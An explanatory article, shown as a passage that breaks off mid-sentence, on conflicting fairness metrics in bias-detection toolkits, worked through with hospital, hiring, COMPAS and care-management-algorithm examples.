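# Conflicting fairness metrics in bias-detection toolkits for clinical prediction and hiring

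## What bias-detection toolkits measure

Bias-detection toolkits are software libraries that compare a predictive model's outputs or errors across groups of people, such as races, sexes or age bands. Many can also adjust the model to reduce the differences. Data scientists run them on models that estimate, for example, which patients will fall seriously ill or which applicants will do well in a job. Each comparison produces a number called a fairness metric. The toolkits offer dozens of these, and the same model can look fair by one and unfair by another. Which metric matters depends on what the model predicts, the consequences of a prediction and what the law requires.

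### From a score to a confusion matrix

The audited models give each person a score, usually between 0 and 1. The organization sets a decision threshold, and the model flags (or, in hiring, recommends) everyone who scores above it. The threshold often depends on capacity. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the toolkit of that name, describes public programs whose staff can help only a fixed number of people, so the model flags that many of the highest scorers. To check the flags, an auditor also needs the label, the recorded outcome that the developers trained the model to predict.

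Suppose that a hospital's model predicts which discharged patients will be back within 30 days, and that a nurse telephones every patient it flags. For the 1,000 patients in group A, the flags and the labels together give a table known as the confusion matrix:

| Group A | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
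| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of the group whose label is positive, 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The selection rate is the share that the model flags, 250 of 1,000, or 25%. Of the 200 patients who returned, the model flagged 150, a true positive rate of 75%. Of the 800 who did not return, it flagged 100, a false positive rate of 12.5%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that were correct, 150 of 250, or 60%. It is easy to confuse with the true positive rate because both have the same 150 patients in the numerator, but the true positive rate divides them by the 200 patients who turned out to need a call, while the positive predictive value divides them by the 250 who got one.

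Calibration concerns the scores before anyone applies a threshold. A model is calibrated for a group if about 30% of members with a score near 0.3 return, and likewise for other scores. Saleiro and colleagues use a looser version that requires only that groups have the same positive predictive value at each score, so a model could meet it while overstating everyone's risk.

Group B also has 1,000 patients, of whom 120 returned. The model flagged 72 of those 120 and 88 of the other 880. Group B's base rate is therefore 12%, its selection rate 16%, its true positive rate 60%, its false positive rate 10% and its positive predictive value 45%.

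### The group metrics

A group metric compares one or more of these rates between groups. In *AI Fairness 360*, the paper behind IBM's toolkit, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) subtract the historically advantaged group's figure from the other group's. The table uses the same method, with group A as the advantaged group. SR is the selection rate, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

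| Metric | Formula | Example | Question in a clinic | Question in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | SR(B) − SR(A) | −0.09 | Do both groups get calls at the same rate? | Does the model recommend both groups at the same rate? |
| Impact ratio | SR(B) ÷ SR(A) | 0.64 | How large is B's call rate as a fraction of A's? | Is B's recommendation rate at least four-fifths of A's? |
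| Equal opportunity difference | TPR(B) − TPR(A) | −0.15 | Of patients who will return, does the same share get a call? | Of applicants who would do the job well, does the same share get a recommendation? |
| Equalized odds difference | The larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, ignoring sign | 0.15 | Does that hold for patients who will return and also for those who will not? | Does that hold for strong applicants and also for weak ones? |
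| Average odds difference | Mean of TPR(B) − TPR(A) and FPR(B) − FPR(A) | −0.0875 | On average over the two kinds of patient, does B get fewer calls? | On average over strong and weak applicants, does B get fewer recommendations? |
| Predictive parity difference | PPV(B) − PPV(A) | −0.15 | Is a call equally often well spent? | Is a recommendation equally often right? |

In US hiring, the four-fifths rule is an enforcement guideline that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a rule that looks neutral. A ratio of 0.64 clearly fails that test. The same ratio is much harder to interpret in the clinic, because even a perfect model, one that flagged exactly the patients who return, would flag 20% of group A and 12% of group B, giving a lower ratio of 0.60. The equal opportunity difference is more informative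 here, since 40% of group B's returning patients got no call, compared with 25% of group A's.

A developer cannot always get good results on every metric. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot be calibrated in each group and also have equal true and false positive rates across groups. Researchers proved this following a dispute over criminal risk scores.

Toolkits also name these metrics inconsistently. *Common fairness metrics*, a page in the guide to a third toolkit, Fairlearn, lists "independence", "group fairness", "statistical parity" and "disparate impact" as other names for demographic parity, which means equal selection rates. AI Fairness 360 uses "disparate impact" only for the ratio of selection rates, and it divides by the rate of the group that the user has declared privileged, whereas the impact ratio divides by the rate of the group selected most often.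 The Aequitas paper by Saleiro and colleagues uses "statistical parity" to mean that each group makes up an equal share of the people flagged. If a clinic has 900 patients in one group and 100 in another and flags 10% of each, it flags 90 and 10, so the selection rates are equal but statistical parity by the Aequitas definition fails badly. Below, "statistical parity" always means equal selection rates.

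### How two gaps can cancel

Average odds difference can be zero even when a model is worse for one group on both error rates, because the gaps in true and false positive rates can cancel. Suppose the model in the example still flags 72 of group B's 120 returning patients, but now flags 242 of the 880 who do not return. Group B's true positive rate is still 15 points below group A's (60% against 75%), and its false positive rate is now 15 points above (27.5% against 12.5%). The model misses more of the group B patients who need a call and flags more of those who do not. The average odds difference is (−0.15 + 0.15) ÷ 2, or zero, while the equalized odds difference is 0.15.

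Bellamy and colleagues interpret a value of zero as equal benefit. This makes sense here if every call counts as a benefit, needed or not, because group B's extra unneeded calls then make up for its shortage of needed ones. But a value of zero does not mean that error rates are equal. IBM's *Average odds difference*, a 2023 help page for the company's model-monitoring product, uses the same signed formula and explains a value of zero as "Both groups have equal odds", which is false in this example.

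Fairlearn's developers ran into the problem when a contributor proposed adding the metric to their library. In the discussion, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one maintainer pointed out that AI Fairness 360 lets gaps with opposite signs cancel, while the proposed code averaged their absolute values. Another was "very surprised", since the point of looking at the two rates separately is to keep one from hiding the other. The developers added an option to the existing function instead of a new metric. Fairlearn now returns the larger of the two gaps by default and their mean on request, and both settings give 0.15 in the example. IBM also documents a version in which nothing cancels, in *Average absolute odds difference metric*.

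### Metrics for individuals

Group metrics can all equal zero even when the model treats two nearly identical people differently. Consistency, a metric that Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, is meant to detect this. Rashed, Kallich and Eltayeb (2024) explain in *Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models* that the software compares each person's prediction with the predictions for that person's nearest neighbors in the data. The score is 1 minus the average gap between a person's prediction and the mean of the neighbors' predictions, so 1 means that similar people always get the same prediction. The score therefore depends on how similarity is defined. If two applicants are neighbors only when they went to the same kind of college, a model that favors certain colleges can still score 1.

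Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership influences changed to match. Computing this requires not just records but a causal model of how, for example, sex affects work history, and people can reasonably disagree about such a model. Bellamy and colleagues mentioned counterfactual fairness only as a possible addition to later releases of their toolkit.

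### AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas

Researchers and companies have published many fairness libraries, among them audit-AI from the hiring-software company pymetrics. Three general-purpose ones serve as the reference here.

AI Fairness 360 is the broadest toolkit. IBM released it in 2018 with 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms, and it became a project of the LF AI Foundation in September 2020 (LF AI, 2020). The user supplies a table of features, labels and protected attributes, such as race or sex, and declares which group is privileged and which label is favorable. In medicine, a user can choose the wrong favorable label. Returning to hospital is a bad outcome, so a user might mark "did not return" as favorable, even though patients in the nurse-call example get help only if they are flagged as likely to return. The software would then compare the rates at which patients are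 not flagged, 84% in group B and 75% in group A, and report a ratio of 1.12, whereas the ratio of call rates is 0.64. The equal opportunity difference would change from −0.15 to +0.025 because it would describe the patients who stayed well instead of those who returned.

Fairlearn began at Microsoft in 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. Its central tool needs only each person's label, prediction and group, according to Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) in *Fairlearn*. The user can supply any function that scores predictions against labels, and the tool computes the score for each group. To measure differences, it subtracts the smallest group value from the largest by default. The user therefore does not have to name a privileged group, but the resulting number does not show which group is worse off. Weerts and colleagues say they avoid legal terms in the documentation because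 fairness in AI is related to anti-discrimination law but distinct from it.

Aequitas came out of the University of Chicago in May 2018 as a tool for policymakers as well as programmers. It requires a label, a score and at least one column of groups, according to its page on PyPI, the Python package index. The metrics listed there all come from the confusion matrix, so they don't include calibration. Aequitas reports ratios to a reference group, which can be the largest group, the historically favored one or the one with the lowest value of the metric. The user also sets a tolerance. Saleiro and colleagues give the example of 0.8, at which any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 passes. That number comes from the four-fifths rule, but Aequitas applies it to error rates, which the rule does not cover. Aequitas at first only audited models. Version 1.0.0 added mitigation, called Aequitas Flow, according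 to DSSG's introduction to the *aequitas* code.

Some of the three toolkits are much better maintained than others. Fairlearn released version 0.13.0 in October 2025 and 0.14.0 on June 7, 2026 (piwheels, *fairlearn*). Much of the newer version appears to be maintenance, since a change list from shortly before the release includes support for newer versions of Python and of a numerical library, plus a bug fix (Fairlearn, *v0.14.0*). AI Fairness 360 released version 0.6.1 in April 2024 (piwheels, *aif360*), and PyPI still listed it as the current release in October 2026. A September 2025 snapshot of the project showed 210 open issues and no new code for nine months (Ecosyste.ms, *GitHub / Trusted-AI / AIF360*). Aequitas released version 1.0.0 in January 2024 (Safety CLI, *Aequitas*), and Cloudsmith still listed it as the stable version in December 2025. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable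 in Open Source?* (2025), a survey of 50 such projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, found similar differences in maintenance. An old release can still compute a true positive rate correctly, but it may stop working with current versions of the software it is used with.

### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

Mitigation means changing something so that a measured difference between groups gets smaller. The change can come before training, during it or after it.

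Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012 and which AI Fairness 360 includes, changes the data. It gives each training record a weight that depends on the person's group and label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

In the hospital example, half of the 2,000 patients are in group B, and 16% of all patients returned. If returning were unrelated to group, group B's returning patients would make up 0.5 × 0.16, or 8%, of the records. They actually make up 6%, so each gets a weight of 8 ÷ 6, about 1.33. Group A's returning patients make up 10% and get a weight of 0.8. After weighting, the training data has a base rate of 16% for both groups. This is a sensible correction if the recorded difference comes from biased record-keeping. If group B really does return less often, the model will tend to overstate its risk and understate group A's.

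Bellamy and colleagues demonstrated reweighing on US census records, with an income above $50,000 as the favorable label. On data held back from training, it changed the difference between women's and men's rates of favorable labels from −0.2021 to −0.0119. The second figure describes the weighted records, not a model's decisions. When they trained models on three standard datasets, reweighing generally brought the fairness metrics closer to parity with little loss of accuracy.

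A fairness constraint changes how a model is trained. The developer might ask for the most accurate model whose false negative rates (the shares of positive cases that it misses) differ between groups by no more than two percentage points. Fairlearn's method penalizes violations of the constraint, with the size of each penalty set by a Lagrange multiplier. It uses these penalties to reweight and relabel the training data, then trains a model on that data with an ordinary learning algorithm. Wherever the gap is still too wide, it raises the penalty and trains again. The final product is a weighted mixture of the models from these rounds. Because it picks among them at random for each prediction, two patients with identical records can get different answers.

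Group-specific thresholds change only a model's outputs. Fairlearn's version takes a finished model and searches for the decision threshold for each group that gives the best performance while meeting a chosen constraint. To close the equal opportunity gap in the example, it could lower group B's threshold until the model caught 75% of that group's returning patients. This would produce more false positives in group B and most likely lower its positive predictive value even further. A hospital that bought its model from a vendor often has no other option, because the other approaches require access to the training data or the learning algorithm. Group-specific thresholds do require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. In hiring, a man and a woman with the same score can get different decisions because of their sex.

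Weerts and colleagues write that it is not possible to fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee its fairness, and that sometimes the right course is not to deploy it.

### What the data do not contain

Every metric in the table above except statistical parity difference and the impact ratio relies on the label being correct. Suppose the hospital records only returns to its own wards, and group B's patients more often go elsewhere when they fall ill again. The label then understates group B's need, and no calculation on the same data can reveal this. In hiring, labels are also missing for rejected applicants, because an employer learns how well someone does the job only after hiring them. Nobody can therefore compute a true positive rate for the full pool of applicants. Selection rates are practical for employers because they need no label, but they don't measure who could have done the job.

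The table also doesn't show what a flag leads to. Saleiro and colleagues distinguish interventions that help, such as housing assistance, from those that punish, such as inspections that end in fines. The harmful error is to miss someone in the first case and to flag someone wrongly in the second. They built this distinction into a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a metric, after both data scientists and policymakers complained of having too many metrics and no guidance in choosing among them.

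The number of people a program can serve also affects which metric is useful. In one project by Saleiro and colleagues, a city wanted to offer support to the 150 people most likely to return to jail, out of about 400,000. A random pick would have been right 4.4% of the time, which implies that about 17,600 people had a positive label. With only 150 places, even a perfect model would miss more than 99% of them overall, so Saleiro and colleagues instead compared false omission rates, the share of unflagged people who turn out to have a positive label. The rate was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people.

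Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. Finer groups can expose a problem that broad ones hide, but they contain fewer people, and fairness metrics are noisy. When Bellamy and colleagues repeated their experiments over 25 random splits of the data, the fairness metrics varied much more than accuracy did, and the uncertainty was substantially higher in the smallest dataset (1,000 records).

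The choice of comparison can change an audit's conclusion even when the other choices are fixed. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care, so that a clinic can offer them help, and compared it with a set of rules meant to mimic a clinician's judgment. The false omission rate was 10% for men and 6.4% for women under the rules, and 8.9% and 5.7% under the model. They concluded that the model was less biased for both sexes. But the ratio between men and women is 1.56 in both cases, so the disparity did not change by the toolkit's own measure. For race, the ratio between white and African American patients fell from 1.39 under the rules to 1.19 under the model. With a tolerance of 0.8, the model passes on race and fails on sex, although its false omission rate is lower than the rules' for all four groups.

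## The COMPAS dispute and the proof that fairness metrics conflict

In 2016 a news organization and the software company Northpointe examined the same criminal risk score, on the same defendants, and disagreed about whether it was biased against Black people. Northpointe sold the score, called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), as an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Both sides had their central figures right, but they had chosen different fairness metrics. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both metrics when base rates differ between groups.

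### Opposite verdicts from the same table

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept the pretrial scores, matched them with later criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe classifies 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reporters combined medium and high into "higher risk" because Northpointe had told practitioners in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones.

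| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

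ProPublica judged COMPAS biased because of its error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk score. COMPAS therefore tended to overstate the risk of Black defendants and understate that of white defendants.

Northpointe, in its *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the finding of racial bias outright. The company's case rested on predictive parity. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how often such scores are right, and by the reporters' own count they were right 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Three researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration, since Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at about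 the same rate. (COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, so only the looser version of calibration applies, the one that compares groups with each other.)

The gap in error rates did not depend on the reporters' choice of 4 as the cutoff. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) also found a significant gap at 7, which some critics preferred because they thought 4 was too low. Among people who did not reoffend, she found that the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in how the reporters assembled their two-year datasets.

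### Why equal predictive value forces unequal error rates

Chouldechova traced the disagreement to an identity that holds for any confusion matrix. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model's correct and incorrect flags number:

true positives = TPR × p × N

false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N

Because 1 − PPV is the share of flags that are incorrect,

false positives ÷ true positives = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

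Substituting the first two lines into the third and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The first factor is the odds of a positive label, which depend on the group and not on the model. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, the other two factors are equal, so if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too.

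In the COMPAS data, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, this difference would have made the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. It was actually 1.91 times as high because the true positive rate was also higher for Black defendants (72% against 52%), although their slightly higher predictive value offset part of that effect. The base rates made some imbalance unavoidable but did not require the imbalance that COMPAS produced.

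Chouldechova calculated that if Black defendants had the same predictive value as white defendants, 59%, and their false positive rate were lowered to the white rate, their false negative rate would have to rise to about 70%. COMPAS would then miss most of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

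She also calculated how the gap affects defendants when everyone with a low score gets one penalty and everyone with a high score gets a heavier one. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score added ten months in custody, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts. Where a high score leads to support instead, as with some scores that probation services use, the same gap would mean that Black defendants more often get help they don't need and white defendants more often miss help they do need.

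### The theorem and its two exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: scores match observed frequencies in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups.
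- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative label have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equalized odds from yes-or-no flags to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Perfect prediction means that everyone with a positive label scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that score would be useless for telling people apart.

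The proof needs little more than arithmetic. Take two new groups, C and D, of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 20% and 10%. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people with a positive label, which is 200 in group C and 100 in group D. Let y be the average score of people with a positive label and x the average for everyone else. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so

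group C: 200y + 800x = 200, or x = 0.25 × (1 − y)

group D: 100y + 900x = 100, or x = 0.11 × (1 − y)

Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If y is lower, people with a negative label have a higher average score in group C than in group D. For example, if people with a positive label average 0.6, those with a negative label average 0.10 in group C and 0.044 in group D.

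Chouldechova's version, which concerns flags, also has an exception for a model that never flags anyone wrongly. Such a model has a positive predictive value of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, and its true positive rates can be equal even if it misses half the positive cases. The theorem about scores still holds in this case. The missed cases would be more common among unflagged people in the group with the higher base rate, so no single score for the unflagged could be calibrated in both groups.

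Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that when base rates differ between groups, statistical parity (equal average scores across groups) is incompatible with calibration, and also with the two balance conditions taken together.

### The same numbers as a disease screen and as a shortlist

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both group C and group D, so it satisfies equalized odds. The table compares this with two alternatives for group D. Each keeps the true positive rate at 80% but changes the false positive rate to make another metric equal across the groups.

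| | Group C | Group D, equalized odds | Group D, equal predictive value | Group D, equal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 80 | 90 | 40 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4.4% | 17.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% | 67% | 33% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% | 12% | 24% |
| Impact ratio, D to C | n/a | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

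As a first example, the table could describe a screening test for a disease, with a biopsy for everyone it flags. Under equalized odds, a sick person has the same 80% chance of detection in either group, which probably matters most in screening. The difference in predictive value would still concern a doctor. More than half of the biopsies in group D find nothing, compared with a third in group C, so patients should know that a positive result means something different for each group. The impact ratio of 0.71 is not alarming, because group D has half as much disease. Raising it to 1.00 would add 70 biopsies of healthy people and find no more cases.

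Equal predictive value is better for group D than equalized odds because it spares 50 healthy people a biopsy without missing any more sick people. Yet the impact ratio falls from 0.71 to 0.50 and equalized odds no longer holds, so a toolkit would report that two metrics got worse. Patients in group C have lost nothing, though they could reasonably ask for a test as good as group D's.

Suppose instead that the flag puts an applicant on an interview shortlist, and the label records whether they would do the job well. An unneeded flag now gives a weak applicant a chance, whereas in the clinic it was a burden. Under equalized odds, the impact ratio of 0.71 is below four-fifths, so it would count as a sign of adverse impact even though strong applicants have the same 80% chance in both groups. Equal predictive value now looks worse than equalized odds, because group D's selection rate drops to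 half of group C's and a weak applicant from group C is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from group D. Equal selection removes the adverse impact, but only a third of the group D applicants interviewed would be suitable, compared with two-thirds for group C. An employer would object to the cost, and strong applicants from group D might suffer if interviewers learned to discount the model's recommendations for their group.

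Chouldechova likewise considers statistical parity well suited to employment and admissions, where it may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predicting recidivism.

Changing a threshold would not produce exactly these alternatives, because it raises or lowers both the true and false positive rates. Cutting group D's false positive rate to 4.4% while still catching 80% of positive cases would require a more accurate model for that group, perhaps one with better data. Lowering group D's threshold is enough to equalize selection, and the extra flags would include some of the 20 positive cases the model had missed. But even if they included all 20, group D's predictive value would be only 42%.

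### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't excuse every gap a toolkit reports. In the nurse-call example, the model had a lower true positive rate for group B than for group A (60% against 75%) and a lower predictive value (45% against 60%). The difference in base rates, 12% for group B and 20% for group A, makes neither gap unavoidable. The model could match group A's results on both measures if its false positive rate for group B were 6.8%. A developer who sees these gaps should look for a cause, such as poorer records for group B, before attributing them to the theorem.

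The theorem also doesn't mean that every pair of fairness metrics conflicts. For example, any model that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) lists metrics including statistical parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness, and cites Kleinberg and colleagues for the claim that these cannot be achieved together except in special cases. But the list omits calibration, which is essential to the theorem.

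The conflict also arises when people estimate the probabilities themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about how the scores are produced, so their result applies equally to a judge or a recruiter. They also write that they don't intend to recommend how to resolve conflicts between definitions. Therefore, neither COMPAS's predictive parity nor its unequal error rates are enough on their own to show whether the score was fair or biased.

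### How much approximate equality helps

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the theorem matters much less in practice than its reputation suggests, because practitioners usually accept small differences between groups. They counted the combinations of base rates, error rates and predictive values, in steps of one percentage point, that satisfy the identity in two groups at once. They found 3,640 combinations when all three metrics had to match exactly and 199,314 when each could differ by up to 10 points. With a tolerance of five points, solutions existed for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points and sometimes 20.

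Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that the closer a model comes to satisfying all three conditions, the closer the data must be to equal base rates or perfect prediction. The theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks toward zero, so it is compatible with the result of Bell and colleagues, who examined tolerances that an organization might actually adopt.

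Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real datasets, covering subjects such as exam results, loan defaults and diabetes. All but three of the 32 combinations of an outcome and a personal attribute had a solution. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the search used the recorded outcomes to pick people who would satisfy the metrics, and a real model has to select people without knowing their outcomes. They acknowledge that how to find models that satisfy the metrics remains an open question.

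Their results are also less encouraging for rare outcomes. The metrics are harder to satisfy together when base rates are 10% and 20% than when they are 40% and 50%, although the gap is the same, and many diseases are even rarer. One of the three failures was an exam outcome with a base rate of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones.

A tolerance in percentage points can also be too loose. If group D's false positive rate were 5%, with everything else as before, its predictive value would be 64%, against 67% for group C. The true positive rates would be equal and the false positive rates would differ by five points, so the model would pass on all three metrics. But a healthy person in group C would still be twice as likely to get a false alarm than one in group D, about the ratio that ProPublica found unacceptable in COMPAS. Aequitas, which compares groups by ratio, would fail this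 model at a tolerance of 0.8. The impact ratio would be 0.52, so the compromise would do little to help an employer worried about adverse impact.

Limited capacity makes a tolerance set in percentage points even easier to meet. Bell and colleagues found that solutions become more common as a program selects fewer people, partly because the selections can be more accurate. But when a program has very few places, as in the city program with room for 150 people, true positive rates are close to zero in every group, so they can't differ by many points.

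*MMM-fair* (Swati, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that helps users explore these compromises by training many candidate models in one run and plotting their accuracy against several fairness metrics. Users can see how much improving one metric would worsen another, but they must decide for themselves which metric deserves priority when they choose a model.

### The assumption behind each metric

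Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) that the choice of fairness metric depends on a belief about the data. They distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know, such as an applicant's ability, from what the records contain, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the first directly, so everyone who applies a fairness metric has to assume something about how the two are related.

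One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get," is that the records are accurate enough that people who look similar on paper really are similar. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a procedure that treats people with similar records similarly also treats truly similar people similarly. The other assumption, "we're all equal," is that the groups do not differ in what matters, so any recorded difference comes from unequal treatment or faulty measurement. They prove that, under this assumption, giving groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination. "We're all equal" can also be a moral position instead of a factual claim. A college might accept that applicants from poor neighborhoods are less well prepared, but decide not to count this against them because it is outside their control.

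*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) draws the distinction between the grade a student received and the grade the student would have received without discrimination. If recorded grades differ between groups, the two assumptions can't both be true.

The same reasoning applies to groups C and D. If the 20% and 10% figures are accurate, true positive rates and predictive values measure what they are meant to, and selecting both groups at equal rates would favor weaker applicants from group D over stronger ones from group C. If the groups are alike and past supervisors underrated people in group D, the impact ratio of 0.71 carries the supervisors' bias into new decisions. Equal error rates can't rule out this bias because they are calculated from the same ratings. It is usually safer to assume that recorded rates are accurate in disease screening,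 at least when a biopsy settles the diagnosis for everyone, and an employer relying on performance ratings has much less reason to assume so.

Friedler and colleagues note that biased measurement may exaggerate a difference between groups that is partly real. In that case neither assumption holds, and choosing a metric requires evidence from outside the dataset about how people got their labels.

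COMPAS may be such a case, because its label is a new arrest, but courts want to know about new crimes, and police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the false positives in the table may therefore be defendants who reoffended without getting caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, the base rates of 51% and 39% partly reflect policing, and so do ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive values.

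## The care-management algorithm and the choice of label

A widely used algorithm in American health care predicted patients' costs to identify those who needed the most care, much as COMPAS used arrests to stand in for crimes. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, although the score looked fair when they checked it against cost.

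### A program for the sick, with places assigned by cost

High-risk care management programs give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Because the programs are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

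Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one such algorithm's scores and the underlying data from a large academic hospital. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

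The algorithm used one year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This choice was reasonable in some ways, because sicker patients generally cost more, claims data record costs well, and one aim of the program was to save money. The rest of the industry also used cost, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. But care management does not lower costs overall. It mainly prevents crises that lead to hospital stays, and it raises spending on services such as primary care.

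### Calibrated for cost but not for health

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score by comparing Black and white patients with the same score, first on the cost of their later care and then on how sick they were.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
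| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated across races for cost but not for health. At the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

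Both results follow from a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to receive the same predicted cost, and the better the algorithm predicted cost, the more closely it reproduced this difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including trouble getting to appointments, less trust in the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

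### Why the usual metrics can look acceptable

A simplified example shows how a whole set of fairness metrics can miss the problem. Groups E and F have 1,000 patients each. In group E, 200 are seriously ill, and all of them get expensive treatment. In group F, 400 are seriously ill, but only 240 of them get expensive treatment. Nobody else has high costs. A model predicts high cost perfectly, and the hospital enrolls everyone the model flags.

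| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 200 | 400 |
| High cost (the label) | 200 | 240 |
| Flagged | 200 | 240 |
| True positive rate, cost label | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, cost label | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value, cost label | 100% | 100% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 24% |
| Share of seriously ill patients flagged | 100% | 60% |

This model predicts its label perfectly, which is an exception to the theorem about conflicting metrics, so it satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration together. Its impact ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, and group F has the higher selection rate. Yet 160 seriously ill patients in group F get no help. The toolkit counts them as true negatives rather than false negatives because their low costs give them negative labels.

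At the hospital, Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile of the score, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of white patients. An auditor looking for adverse impact on Black patients would have found none. One who applied the four-fifths rule in both directions would have found an impact ratio of 0.63 for white patients and might have concluded that the algorithm was biased against them. Equalizing the selection rates would then have taken places from Black patients, even though they averaged more active chronic conditions than white patients (1.9 against 1.2).

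This kind of error is called label bias. Autor (2025), in the MIT lecture *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, defines it by comparing true need, Y\*, which nobody observes, with the label Ỹ used in its place. The label can be right on average across all patients and still be wrong in opposite directions for the two groups:

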